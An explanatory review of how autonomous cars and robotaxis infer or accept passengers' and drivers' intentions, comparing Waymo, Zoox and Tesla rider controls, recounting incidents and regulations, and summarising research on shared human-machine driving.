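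In interviews with robotaxi riders, *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) found more indifference than resistance to cabin recording. Some riders thought a machine was less intrusive than a human driver. Others were resigned to being recorded because they felt they had little control over their privacy. One believed the camera was only for calls and recorded nothing. Neither that resignation nor that belief should be treated as informed consent.

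A passenger may also be less able to object than an owner. For *Privacy Perceptions in Sensor-Powered Smart Vehicle Cabins*, Li, Yu and Yang (2026) interviewed 18 people aged 22 to 34 about their own, rented and ride-hailing cars. For people who didn't own the car, privacy depended partly on whether they trusted someone who wasn't there, such as the owner or the next renter. Some participants also described hiding their phone screens or holding back in conversation around companions. A car that sensed a passenger's distress and mentioned it aloud could reveal it to the person beside her.

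Intent2Drive's results give designers a reason to collect less personal data. The most useful input was the purpose and circumstances of the trip, which a passenger could choose to supply in one sentence when booking. Reading her messages or calendar to get this information would be more intrusive than any camera. Personal attributes such as gender, occupation and medical conditions added less than three points to the objective score at the stage where Luo and colleagues introduced them.

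Those attributes also create a risk of overruling people. If most participants with an anxiety disorder preferred a gentle drive, a model could learn to slow the car even for an anxious passenger who had clearly asked it to hurry. Intent2Drive puts the passenger's words and all the other cues into the same model, with no rule that a clear request takes priority. It reports no test of whether changing only the gender or medical condition in a record changes the driving style, although it calls for fairness evaluations across groups of users. It also concedes that two people who both want an "aggressive" drive may disagree about an acceptable following distance.

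Even a fairly accurate system would raise many false alarms, because serious trouble is rare. Suppose 20 passengers in 10,000 need urgent help. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would find 18 of the 20, along with 499 passengers who are fine. Only 3.5% of its alarms would be correct. Driving to a hospital after each alarm would ruin about 28 trips for every person helped, whereas asking "Are you all right?" would delay most of the 499 by only a few seconds.

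How much a car may do without asking could therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Braking more gently for someone who seems queasy does almost no harm if she turns out to be well. Abandoning her trip by mistake would be much worse, and the manager with motion sickness had not made clear whether she wanted the car to stop or just slow down. A passenger who can answer should decide that herself. Silence is harder to interpret, as the calls about sleeping riders in Austin show, but it is a good reason to bring in a person.

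The strongest argument for inference is that some passengers can't answer at all, such as someone having a stroke or a person who cannot speak. Intent2Drive has not been tested with such passengers. All six published cases include something the passenger said, and the researchers never removed the words to see how well the other cues worked alone. Every participant was an adult who could describe their own needs, and only three were 65 or older. Recognising an emergency still depends partly on people. When a woman gave birth in a Waymo in December 2025, the company's support team detected "unusual activity", called her to check, and alerted the emergency services (Har, 2025, *A San Francisco woman just gave birth in a Waymo robotaxi*).

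## What users can and cannot command in cars now on the road

Robotaxi passengers can tell the car some of what they want instead of waiting for it to infer their wishes. Waymo, Amazon's Zoox and Tesla carry passengers in the United States without a driver, and each lets them choose a destination, end a ride early and call a human agent. Waymo and Tesla also let them set the temperature and the music. But the companies' guides for riders describe almost no way to influence how the car drives.

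### Three sets of controls

The table below compares the controls listed in Waymo's *In-car features*, Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) and Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026). The Cybercab is a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. The entry on changing a Waymo's destination comes from Capital One's *A Guide to Using Waymo Taxis*. Zoox may have added controls since September 2025, the date of its manual.

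| What the passenger wants | Waymo | Zoox | Tesla Cybercab |
|---|---|---|---|
| To change the destination | Possible during the ride, perhaps at a different price | No method listed | Edit it in the app |
| To end the ride early | "Pull over" in the app or on the screen | "Pull Over" on the screen, or ask an agent | "Pull Over" on the screen or in the app, or a STOP button on the ceiling |
| *What happens next* | The car looks for a safe spot, and an agent may call | An agent confirms the request, then the car pulls over when it is safe | The car pulls over as soon as it safely can, and an agent may call |
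| To reach an agent | Screen or app | Screen, ceiling button, phone, or app in some cities | Screen or phone |
| To open the door | No instructions listed | Screen, once the car has parked safely; a manual handle for emergencies | Screen or a light pull on the door lever; a full pull in an emergency |
| To talk to an automated assistant | None listed | None listed | None listed, but press reports of a ride describe one |

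Waymo also offers rides with up to four stops but rules out drive-through restaurants, according to its *At a glance*. Waymo's *Accessibility features* describes a saved setting called "Minimize walking time", which affects where the car pulls up. This setting would suit the woman with the heavy suitcase, but she might not think to look for it under accessibility.

Waymo and Tesla let passengers personalise the cabin much more than the drive. Waymo saves its customers' choices of temperature, legroom and audio, and Tesla promises on its *Robotaxi* page to carry climate and media settings over from one ride to the next. None of these guides lists a setting for gentle braking, which a carsick passenger might want. Tesla owners can choose between speed profiles, but the Cybercab guide doesn't mention them.

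### Where a request goes

When a passenger presses "Pull Over" in a Waymo or a Cybercab, the request seems to go straight to the driving software. The car starts looking for a place to stop, and an agent may get in touch to check that everything is all right. A Waymo passenger can also cancel the request. In a Zoox, an agent confirms the request over the speakers before the car pulls over.

Zoox's procedure takes longer. If the confirmation took 20 seconds, a car at 50 km/h would travel another 280 metres before it began to look for a place to stop. A spoken confirmation could also be difficult for a passenger who is deaf or afraid of the person next to her. But requiring confirmation prevents accidental stops. Evinced, an accessibility company, describes a Zoox ride with a blind passenger, Lucy Greco, who tried to read the Braille label on the emergency button above her head and set off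 a call with the light pressure of her fingers. Her group only had to explain the mistake to an agent, but if the button had controlled the brakes, she might have stopped the car in traffic.

That button only calls Zoox's own agents, not the emergency services, and an agent then decides whether to make the car pull over. MOIA's *In urgent cases, you can reach the fleet control center* describes a similar arrangement in a German service that still has safety drivers on board. The service's red button is labelled "SOS/Stop", but MOIA describes its effect as a call to the control centre. Passengers who misuse it may lose their place in the test.

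Tesla gives passengers the most direct controls but rather confusing instructions. It recommends "Pull Over" when a situation "is not immediately dangerous" and lists the STOP button as another way to request this, but elsewhere in its guide reserves that button for emergencies. Both controls should bring the car to the side of the road. If the car doesn't stop, or the passenger is in imminent danger, she can pull the door lever all the way up. This releases the door mechanically and makes the car stop in its lane, although at motorway speeds it may pull over instead. A light pull during the ride has no effect.

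When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in June 2025, passengers had separate buttons for pulling over and for stopping in the lane, according to Engadget's *Tesla’s first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas*. In the Cybercab, according to its guide, passengers can stop in the lane only by using the door lever. To stop the car at once, a passenger therefore has to open a door while it is moving, which Tesla warns could lead to serious injury or death.

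Getting out has its own rules. A Zoox opens its kerbside doors only after it has parked somewhere safe. If it stops unexpectedly, Zoox wants passengers to stay belted in until the car moves on or an agent contacts them. Stepping out into a live traffic lane is more dangerous than staying inside. Passengers may use the manual handle if an agent tells them to leave, or in an emergency when they can't reach an agent.

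Agents can't always correct a problem quickly, either. The Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH* describes videos that a passenger in Dallas posted in April 2026. His robotaxi also tried to drop him off 2.6 miles from his destination and circled a hotel five times. Tesla's staff needed several minutes to redirect it. One agent asked the passenger whether he could change the destination on the main screen, apparently relying on him to give the command.

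### A Cybercab that wouldn't stop

In November 2026, the former *Top Gear* presenter Jeremy Clarkson described two Cybercab rides in Austin in his *Sunday Times* column. According to Potter's *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride*, the first car stopped around the corner from the pick-up point and stayed there while its assistant said it was already driving. A Tesla agent eventually told Clarkson to cancel the ride and book another car.

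The second Cybercab drove well at first, and Clarkson passed the time asking its assistant about the football club Tottenham Hotspur. According to Al Bayan's *تاكسي تسلا ذاتي القيادة يتمرد على إعلامي «توب غير» ويرفض التوقف* (2026), the trouble began near his destination. The car drove on instead of stopping, and the assistant said it was looking for a safe place. Clarkson watched it pass several places that seemed suitable. He also reported that it ran red lights, braked for obstacles that didn't exist and got stuck in front of a self-driving shopping trolley.

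Jeremy Clarkson repeatedly asked a Tesla Cybercab to stop and open its doors. It stopped once, but drove off again before finally letting him out. *Jeremy Clarkson tries out the Tesla Cybercab in Texas* (Renesis, 2026) quotes him describing about ten worrying minutes in which "there was absolutely nothing I could do".

This is one passenger's account, retold by other journalists. Neither Potter nor Al Bayan includes a reply from Tesla, and they seem to disagree about whether the car ran the red lights before or after it neared the destination. Potter and Renesis quote different words for what looks like the same closing remark, so at least one is probably paraphrasing. Renesis advises readers to be skeptical of Clarkson, who is known for exaggeration. Potter adds that Tesla had roughly 1,300 robotaxis registered in Texas that month, and one bad ride can't show how often the others go wrong.

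If the account is broadly right, running red lights and braking for no reason were driving faults, with or without a passenger on board. The failure to stop is harder to classify because none of the three articles explains how he asked.

If he spoke to the assistant, his request may never have reached the driving software, because a chatbot that can hold a conversation doesn't necessarily control the brakes. That would be a clear and predictable failure to heed his intent, since a passenger who can chat with a car will expect it to understand "stop".

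If he pressed "Pull Over" instead, the button couldn't have helped, because the car had already reached the end of the trip and was searching for a place to stop. The system would have had the right information about what he wanted but lacked the driving skill to do it. An overly cautious rule about where to park would have had the same effect.

According to Tesla's guide, Clarkson could also have stopped the car in its lane by pulling the door lever all the way. Perhaps he didn't know this, thought it too dangerous, or tried it without success. Al Bayan also points out that Tesla provides several ways to open the doors, and that Clarkson's account doesn't explain why the car didn't respond. But a control that passengers have to learn about from a manual is little help to someone who is already frightened.

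A limit on the search would have helped whichever explanation is right. After two minutes without success, for example, the car could have shown him the nearest possible places and let him choose, or connected him to an agent who could see the street. He had already spotted several places, but the car did not use this information.

### Through the cones on Highway 101

ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) reports that Elliot Slade was about five minutes into a Waymo ride back to San Francisco on Highway 101 in May 2026 when the car came to a construction zone. By his account, it first tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and sped up. A highway patrol car chased it, with shouts of "Stop Waymo". The car eventually left the construction zone and took an exit into a residential neighbourhood. Slade and his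 fiancé had feared for their lives, and he took an Uber home.

Waymo's reported statement to the station was much more general and did not address Slade's description of the ride. It said the company had identified areas for improvement in how its cars handle construction zones, and had voluntarily restricted their access to motorways while it worked on improvements. Waymo also recalled the software in almost 4,000 cars, and records show seven cases on Bay Area roads in a single day that May. The restriction and the recall amount to an admission that its cars had a problem.

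This was a driving fault. ABC7 doesn't report that Slade asked the car to stop, so the car may not have ignored a command. He obviously didn't want it to drive through a row of cones, but passengers shouldn't have to tell a car to avoid them. Better information might have prevented the incident. Scott Moura, of the University of California, Berkeley, told the station that transport agencies already send roadwork details to data exchanges that connect to vehicles.

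A stop button might not have helped, either. Stopping among the cones could have left the car in the path of construction vehicles, or somewhere Slade and his fiancé couldn't safely get out. It was probably better to leave the construction zone before stopping, although it would have been much better not to enter it.

Only the police wanted the car to stop, and they weren't its users. An officer's order should normally take priority over a passenger's wishes, which is why the United Kingdom wanted the UN rules to cover instructions from road safety agents. Neither Slade's account nor Waymo's statement explains why the car kept going while the patrol car followed it.

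### Why operators keep control narrow

Operators have good reason to give passengers so little control, since nobody checks whether a robotaxi passenger is sober, attentive or even awake. Carlson and Lung describe how Ditto Kasendar fell asleep on a six-minute Waymo ride home from a party in Los Angeles. A Waymo agent tried repeatedly to wake him through the speakers, then called 911. Nearly an hour after the trip had ended, firefighters opened the door to check on him. Company rules often require such a call when a passenger doesn't respond, and emergency crews have to assume the worst.

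Other passengers misbehave. Neuman reports that Waymo disabled a car and alerted the police because two 15-year-olds were allegedly drinking inside and shooting toy guns from it. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has complained that passengers do "unspeakable things" in Cybercabs (Pappas, 2026, *Musk Says Passengers Do 'Unspeakable Things' In Tesla Cybercabs*). Tesla bars children under 13 from the Cybercab, but a company can't assume that everyone will follow its rules.

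Robotaxi passengers would make poor supervisors of a moving car. A drunk man might demand a U-turn, and bored teenagers might make the car brake for fun. Even a sober adult who has been reading her phone doesn't know what is behind the car. If the car obeys a bad command and people are hurt, the operator has to deal with them and with the regulator. Zoox therefore tells passengers to follow the directions of its agents, who are "responsible for the safe, efficient execution of the service". A Tesla driver who wrote in Electrek wanted to control his car's speed because he was responsible for it. By the same reasoning, a robotaxi company should have the final decision on how its cars drive.

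Operators sometimes extend that authority to the destination. Benzinga's *Waymo's Solution After Cutting A Ride Short?* reports that Waymo ended Sam Schwartz's ride early in May 2026 after its staff learned of a planned protest. An agent suggested that he take another service, "probably Uber or Lyft". Keeping a driverless car away from a crowd may well have been sensible, but a taxi driver could have asked Schwartz whether he preferred to get out or go around the protest, and might have known a route.

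The sleeping passengers support only part of the operators' case. Kasendar's ride is a good reason to have agents and cabin cameras. But he gave the car no command, let alone a dangerous one, so his ride has little bearing on how much an alert passenger should be able to ask for.

The case for limiting what passengers can command is strongest for commands that could hurt other people. It is much weaker for requests such as braking more softly or stopping on the near side of the street instead of the far side, when both are legal. Even a drunk passenger can make those requests without endangering anyone. Operators could reasonably object that each extra option takes time to build and test and that passengers may not use it, but they shouldn't present those objections as safety concerns.

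Outsiders also have difficulty finding out how well the existing controls work. Zoox forbids passengers to test the vehicle or the service during a ride. The rule makes sense on a public road, where a passenger trying out the emergency button could inconvenience everyone behind. But it means the public learns much of what it knows about these controls from people like Clarkson, who needed them unexpectedly and then wrote about it.

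### Stopping and speeding up

A request to stop should carry much more weight than a request to go faster. A passenger who is refused more speed only arrives later, but if the car drives on indefinitely after she asks to stop, the company is carrying her somewhere against her will. She may also know something the sensors have missed, such as that she is about to vomit or that the man beside her is threatening her.

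The software also has to stop the car well whether or not passengers can request it. Waymo programs its cars to pull over, or if necessary stop in the road, when they determine that this is safest. According to Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi*, the company's robotaxis should stop in the lane after a collision, switch on the hazard lights and connect to an agent. A passenger's request to stop can therefore trigger a manoeuvre that engineers have already built and tested. But a request to go faster would require the car to exceed the speed its planner calculated to be appropriate, and the extra risk would fall partly on other people for as long as the request applied.

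Accidental button presses also tend to do less harm than misunderstood speech. A passenger who touches "Pull Over" by mistake loses a minute or two, and in a Waymo she can cancel. But if the car mistakes a remark about a fast song for a request to hurry, it may hurry for several kilometres when nobody wanted it to.

However, "stop" can mean "pull over when you can" or "stop right here", and the second can be dangerous. Suppose a driver comes upon a robotaxi standing in her lane, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². Her stopping distance is

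d = 1.5v + v² / (2 × 6)

where v is her speed in metres per second. At 50 km/h she needs about 37 metres. At 110 km/h she needs about 124, which she may not have if a lorry was blocking her view. Tesla's exception for motorways is therefore reasonable, and so is Zoox's warning that its vehicle may not pull over immediately. On a quiet street, an immediate stop in the lane is often only a nuisance to the cars behind. That makes it a pity that a Cybercab passenger has to open a door to get one.

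A passenger can accept some delay if she knows that the car has registered her request. The screen could confirm the request, mark the planned stopping place and count down the distance to it. Clarkson heard only that his car was looking for somewhere safe, and after it had passed several suitable places, he had little reason to believe it would find one.

### What the law asks for

The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires that occupants have a means to request a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which stops the vehicle while keeping the danger to traffic low. The passenger decides to end the ride, and the system determines how and where to stop. This division is sensible, but it allows a long search like the one Clarkson described if the system classifies every nearby place as unsafe.

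The UN rules adopted in June 2026 rely more on the manufacturer's safety case. For a car without pedals, a convincing safety case should cover what happens when a passenger wants to get out but the car can't find a place to stop.

In the United States, the main federal dispute about the Cybercab is over its equipment. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and they can apply for an exemption if a design doesn't meet them. Bode (2026), in *robotaxis*, reports that Zoox obtained an exemption in the summer of 2026, while Tesla put the Cybercab on the road without going through the exemption process. In September, NHTSA began investigating whether the car complies. Al Bayan adds that the agency is paying particular attention to the missing steering wheel and pedals. Ann Carlson, who used to run NHTSA, took the investigation as a sign that the agency was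 "super frustrated with Tesla".

Tesla could win that dispute without showing that "Pull Over" works, and an exemption for Zoox is not evidence that its agents confirm requests quickly. Every earlier passenger car had a steering wheel and brake pedal that someone inside could use to stop it, so regulators hardly needed a separate rule about stop requests. The lack of such a rule becomes apparent in a car without those controls.

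State rules have focused more on letting passengers talk to someone than on making cars follow passengers' commands. California's 2018 rules for testing cars without a driver required a communication link between passengers and a remote operator in case something went wrong. But the operator may be able to do no more than ask the passenger whether she can change the destination herself, as Tesla's agent did in Dallas.

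### Talking to the car

Voice control could reduce the confusion over buttons, levers and menus. In June 2026, Musk said that in about three months Tesla would let people direct Full Self-Driving through the chatbot Grok. In July, IT之家's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能* (2026) reported that Musk's timetables often slip and that Tesla had not announced an official date.

By then, Grok could answer general questions, add a stop and change the route during a drive. It could also remind an owner to take a gym bag out of the boot when he got home. But a driver who wanted Full Self-Driving to take a different turning sometimes had to hint at it by switching on the indicator early.

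The planned feature would go further. In IT之家's examples, a user tells the car to turn left at the stop sign ahead, or to drive to Costco and park well away from other vehicles. A technology journalist who owns a Tesla wrote that the system would be at least twice as useful in residential areas if he could say "that house" and have the car pull up at the right driveway and remember it. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, replied, "Working on it".

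Adding a stop is easier, because the words only have to produce an address for the route planner. To act on "that house", the system has to match the words to something its cameras can see and plan a trajectory to it. The Talk2Car researchers collected requests of this kind in 2019. The released models in Language2Drive mostly failed when a passenger named a parking space. Tesla has far more driving data than those researchers, but it will need to show that its cars respond to the words instead of parking where they would have parked without them.

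Three months from June would have been September, and Tesla's Cybercab guide, dated 4 September, still directs passengers to the app to change their destination. This suggests that they couldn't yet do it by speaking. Two months later, the assistant in Clarkson's car could evidently hold a good conversation, but that didn't get him out any sooner.

Some Chinese carmakers moved earlier. Li Auto said in 2025 that its driver-assistance system, which uses a vision-language-action (VLA) model, would accept spoken requests to speed up, slow down or pull over. A supervising driver can brake if the car misunderstands, but a robotaxi passenger can't, so it would make sense for robotaxi operators to start with requests that do little harm when the car gets them wrong, such as an extra stop or a different side of the street.

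Passengers will still need a button to stop the car, because spoken commands were too slow and unreliable in tests by the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover.

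## Sharing the driving between person and machine

Robotaxi companies have removed the driver and left passengers with a few buttons. Some researchers would rather keep a person involved in the driving, an idea often called hybrid intelligence. Nanning Zheng and colleagues make the general case for it in *Hybrid-Augmented Intelligence* (2017), arguing that many human problems are so uncertain and open-ended that no machine, however intelligent, can completely replace people. They conclude that AI systems should include either a person or a model of how people think.

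Robotaxis count against the strongest version of this argument because they complete ordinary trips with nobody at the wheel, although their operators still employ people to help cars that get stuck. The proposal to include a person is the part that matters for user intent, because a model of human thinking would run without users and give them no more say in a drive.

Chen and colleagues, whose survey was the source for the claim that designers overlook intent, list hybrid intelligence as a direction for future research. They call human intelligence "the mentor of machine intelligence" because machines will learn to solve problems from what people do. They also want people in the loop to help cars cope with difficult situations. These are two different jobs, though the survey treats them as one idea. A mentor teaches the system during training, and the lessons apply to every user. Someone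 who guides the car on the road affects only the current drive, and can tell the car what they want from it.

### Teaching by taking over

A model trained by reinforcement learning makes many mistakes before it drives well. *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes Hug-DRL, a method in which a person watches the model during training and takes over when it does something unreasonable.

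*Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) distinguishes a person's intervention, which is the decision to take some or all control, from their demonstration, which is what they do next. Suppose the model drifts towards a parked van, and the trainer grabs the wheel and steers around it. The intervention marks a situation the model was handling badly, and the demonstration is an example of how to handle it. The software stores the trainer's action along with the reward and the situation that followed.

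Both methods use an actor-critic design, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much reward they will eventually bring. Hug-DRL modifies both networks so that they can learn from the trainer's actions as well as the model's own. The method with prioritised experience also changes how often training reuses the stored demonstrations, and adjusts the reward where a person intervened.

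Forty people took part in the Hug-DRL experiments. The results suggest that their guidance made training more efficient and improved the model's driving, and that trainers needed no particular expertise or experience. This helps developers because ordinary drivers are easier to recruit than experts. But the trainers were correcting unreasonable driving, so developers can learn little from those corrections about what a future user would want from a reasonable drive.

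*HAIM-DRL* (2024), a later paper on training with a person in the loop, criticises methods that give people a passive role, such as suggesting good actions or judging finished drives. It argues that these methods let the model explore without sufficient safeguards. Unlike someone who rates the drive afterwards, a trainer with a steering wheel can prevent a crash.

For learning preferences, however, the passive role has an advantage. A carsick passenger can easily say which of two rides she preferred. If she took the wheel, she would show the model how she drives, but Basu and colleagues found that people generally prefer a more defensive style than their own. It would make sense to use interventions to teach a model what it must never do, and ratings to teach it which acceptable drives people like.

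### Blending two steering angles

Shared control lets the person and the machine influence the car at the same time. In some designs, the driver feels the automation's input as a force in the steering wheel. A steer-by-wire car has no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, so software can combine the two inputs before the wheels turn.

Qin Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *A Human-Oriented Cooperative Driving Approach*, present a system of this kind, HOCD. Their team includes Jianru Xue, a co-author of the 2017 paper on hybrid intelligence, and Chen Lv, a co-author of the survey. HOCD calculates the angle of the front wheels as

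δ = λδₐ + (1 − λ)δₕ

where δₐ is the angle the automation wants, δₕ is the angle the driver wants, and λ is the automation's share of control, between 0 and 1. The driver's share is 1 − λ.

Suppose a driver steers 4° to the left to avoid a pothole, while the automation steers 1° to the right to stay in the middle of the lane. If left is positive, a driver's share of 0.3 gives

δ = 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 4 = 0.5°

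and a share of 0.7 gives

δ = 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 4 = 2.5°

No fixed share of control suits both deliberate and accidental steering. In this example, the same steering input turns the wheels five times as far when the driver's share is 0.7 as when it is 0.3. If the driver steers left to avoid a pothole, the car may still hit it with a share of 0.3. If the driver steers left by accident while looking at a phone, a share of 0.7 could take the car into the next lane.

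Averaging can also produce steering that fits neither the driver's plan nor the automation's. If the driver steers 4° left to pass an obstacle and the automation steers 4° right, weighting the two equally sends the car straight at the obstacle. HOCD is designed to reduce such disagreements by planning a path based on the driver's intention before it blends the steering.

It learns this intention from the turn signal. When the driver signals a lane change, the software checks whether the move is safe. It generates many possible trajectories and rejects those that turn too sharply, accelerate too hard or lead to a collision. It then picks the one with the lowest cost:

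C = w₁ × discomfort + w₂ × mismatch + w₃ × time

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the importance of each term. Discomfort depends on jerk, and time is how long the manoeuvre takes. Mismatch is the squared distance from the lane the driver wants plus the squared difference from the target speed, added up over the whole trajectory. If the driver signals for a lane 3.5 metres to the left, a trajectory that stays in the current lane for four seconds has a mismatch of 3.5² × 4 = 49 from its position alone. One that changes lanes promptly has a much smaller mismatch. If the lane change isn't safe, the software plans a safe trajectory instead of following the signal.

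A turn signal conveys no more information than a navigation command, but the driver chooses when to signal and can add detail with the steering wheel.

### How HOCD divides control

HOCD also takes into account whether the driver is concentrated, normal or distracted. Qin Wang and colleagues give the system this state as a number and describe no camera or other sensor that would measure it. A real car would need such a sensor, and the research on cabin sensors suggests that it would sometimes be wrong.

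A neural network trained by reinforcement learning sets λ. The reward penalises collisions, straying from the planned path, sideways acceleration and jerk, and sudden changes in λ. It also penalises conflict, which is

|δ − δₕ| + |sₕ − λ|

where sₕ is the number for the driver's state. In simulation, the automation's share settled at about 0.2 for a concentrated driver, 0.5 for a normal one and 0.8 for a distracted one. The second part of the conflict formula directly rewards the network for matching λ to the driver's state, so this pattern is not evidence that these shares are the right ones. The network does more than apply a fixed rule, though. On entering a bend, it reduced the automation's share to let the driver start the turn, then increased it to help.

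In one simulated test, the driver wants to move left to overtake a slow vehicle but hasn't noticed a hazard in the left lane. The automation at first gives way to the driver, then sharply increases its share of control and overtakes on the right. This is a good compromise because the driver still gets past the slow vehicle.

In another example, the automation fails about 40 metres before an obstacle, alerts the driver and hands over all control. At the test speed of 60 km/h, the car covers that distance in about 2.4 seconds. The example assumes that the system can detect its own failure.

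### What seven drivers experienced

Qin Wang and colleagues also tested HOCD with seven people aged 22 to 27 in a driving simulator. The participants steered while software managed the speed, and they had to press a button on the steering wheel whenever an indicator lit up. They drove without help and with three forms of shared control, and didn't know which was which. The three forms were HOCD, a fixed equal split between driver and machine, and a split set by a formula based on the driver's involvement and ability. The table gives the averages. Lower is better except for satisfaction, which runs from 0 to 4.

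| Measure | No help | Fixed shares | Formula | HOCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straying from the path | 22.5 | 11.4 | 11.1 | 9.8 |
| Steering effort | 9.4 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 6.1 |
| Reaction time for the button | 0.79 s | 0.79 s | 0.80 s | 0.66 s |
| Conflict with the driver's steering | Not applicable | 7.8 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Satisfaction | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

All three forms of shared control kept the car closer to its path, but with fixed shares, people put about twice as much effort into steering as with no help. A likely reason is that a driver with only half the control has to turn the wheel further to get the same response.

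HOCD's low conflict score is weaker evidence than its improvements in effort and reaction time, because the researchers had trained the network to reduce the gap between the driver's steering and the car's, which is what the score measures. The reward did not include effort or reaction time. The sample was only seven young drivers, all in a "normal" state, so the comparison does not show how HOCD performs with distracted drivers. None of the measures records how often the car carried out the manoeuvre the driver had signalled. Qin Wang and colleagues have not yet tested HOCD in a real car, but they plan to.

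A distracted driver's small share could also become a problem when they look up and need to react. With a share of 0.2, a driver who sees a cyclist and wants to turn the wheels 4° has to steer by 20° if the automation is holding the wheels straight. At SAE Level 2, drivers should get control as soon as they ask for it, so HOCD would have to detect within a fraction of a second that the driver was paying attention again.

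### Correcting a prediction instead of steering

A driver can also help the car without steering it. *Hybrid Eyes* (Chao Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2022) lets drivers correct the car's predictions about other vehicles. Suppose a slow lorry is in the right-hand lane, which is about to end. The software predicts that the lorry will go straight on, but the driver has seen the road sign and knows it will have to move over. The driver looks at the lorry and double-taps the steering wheel. An eye tracker identifies the lorry, and the software adds the prediction that it will move into the car's lane. The planner then updates its plan and may slow the car to leave a gap.

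The researchers, from Honda and Eindhoven University of Technology, ran their study in a simulator, using prediction software already used on public motorways. Fifteen people drove three sessions each, with the new feature available only in the second. The car followed another vehicle by less than two seconds an average of 4.8 times per session with the feature and 7.0 times without it. The feature improved the driving but made no significant difference to how participants rated the experience or how much they trusted the system.

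On average, only 48.7% of a participant's inputs changed what the car did. Sometimes no change was necessary, because the other vehicle was fast enough or far enough away. In other cases, the software's limits prevented a change. For example, it ignored vehicles more than 100 metres ahead, even if the driver could already tell that one was going to cut in. Nine of the 15 participants found it annoying or confusing when nothing happened. The display showed that the car had registered their input but not why the plan stayed the same, so they couldn't tell an unnecessary warning from one that the car should have acted on.

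This approach limits the harm a mistaken driver can do. If the lorry never moves over, the car has only left room for it, whereas a driver's mistake in a car that blends steering may make the car start to leave its lane. But even a prediction can have effects that the driver didn't intend. Five participants disliked how abruptly the car responded, and one said that an immediate lane change was "too much". They wanted to warn the car, but the warning triggered a manoeuvre they hadn't asked for.

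Four participants felt they had to keep helping the car, which made them doubt that it could drive without their help. One said, "If I start indicating all the time, it does not feel automated."

### Fridman's case for keeping the driver

*Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Fridman, 2019) describes a prototype car from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) whose whole design centers on the driver. The person and the machine pass control back and forth, and the driver can speak a command or apply force to the steering wheel. Cameras monitor the road and the driver, and software combines what they detect into an estimate of risk. The estimate rises when, for example, someone driving manually keeps glancing at a phone, or a pedestrian is nearby while the machine is driving.

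Fridman argues that the six SAE levels are a poor guide for designers and that only two categories, full autonomy and shared autonomy, are useful. A fully autonomous car needs exceptional perception and planning, because nobody can help it with rare situations. In a car with shared autonomy, perception and planning only have to be good, but the car must be exceptional at sensing the driver's state, communicating with the driver and adapting to them.

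The prototype learns from the driver's steering whenever they are in control, and uses what it learns to choose among possible trajectories. The person teaching the car is therefore also its user. Fridman thinks the driver would then share responsibility for the car's mistakes, much as a trainer is partly responsible for a horse. But Basu and colleagues found that drivers may not enjoy being driven the way they drive.

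The prototype also shows the driver what its software has detected and how uncertain it is. Fridman considers this more useful than hiding imperfections, because a driver who knows the car's limits knows when to step in. He presents a design and argues for it but reports no trial with users, so his paper has no evidence that ordinary drivers would do well with the car.

Fridman argues that whether people and machines should share the driving depends on which is harder to achieve, perfect driving or "perfectly managing the trust and attention of a human being". He believes driving is much harder. Robotaxis have since weakened his case that driving is so hard, and research on how people supervise automation has weakened his case that managing their trust and attention is easier.

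### When the car fails without a warning

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Jiyao Wang, He and colleagues (2026) studied silent failures, in which a Level 2 car misses a hazard and doesn't warn its driver. Each of 48 experienced drivers encountered six such failures in a moving simulator. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind an advertising board, and in another, a parked car pulled out in front of the driver's car. The hazard, or a clue to it such as the board, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds.

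The driver never took over in 32 of the 218 events in the results (about 15%). Averaged over all the events, drivers took control only 1.1 seconds before the available time ran out. A car at 50 km/h travels about 15 metres in that time, and needs about 16 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s².

Drivers on real roads may well do worse. The participants had practised with a silent failure beforehand, so they knew the car could miss things. The researchers also counted a takeover as successful as soon as the driver steered by more than 10° or pressed the brake past a tenth of its travel. The simulator then skipped the rest of the event, so some of these takeovers might have ended in a crash.

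The study also tested whether showing drivers what the car had detected and planned to do would help them. Some drivers saw coloured boxes around detected objects, some saw the car's planned path, some saw both and some saw neither. During a failure, the pedestrian might have no box, or the path might lead straight through them.

Drivers rated their awareness of the situation higher when they saw the boxes. They reported more trust when they saw the planned path, with or without the boxes. The increase in trust is worrying because they gave these ratings after events in which the car had failed. Showing the boxes and the path together produced less awareness than the boxes alone, perhaps because the view was too cluttered.

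None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. A further analysis suggests they helped indirectly by raising awareness. But participants rated their awareness after each event, so those who reacted in time may have concluded they had been alert. Fridman's advice to show drivers what the car sees is sensible, but these results suggest that showing more can increase drivers' trust without making them better at supervising the car.

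### Owners who misunderstand their cars

Supervision is harder still for drivers who misunderstand their role. For *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,260 owners of cars with partial automation for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They asked about cooperative steering, in which the car's lane-centring stays on while the driver steers within the lane. Ford and Nissan systems worked this way at the time, but Tesla and General Motors systems did not.

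Most owners of each of the four makes thought their cars had cooperative steering. A Tesla driver who nudges the wheel to move away from a lorry might therefore let go, believing the lane-centring is still on. Many owners whose systems required hands on the wheel also thought they could drive hands-free for long periods, while some owners of hands-free systems wrongly thought they couldn't.

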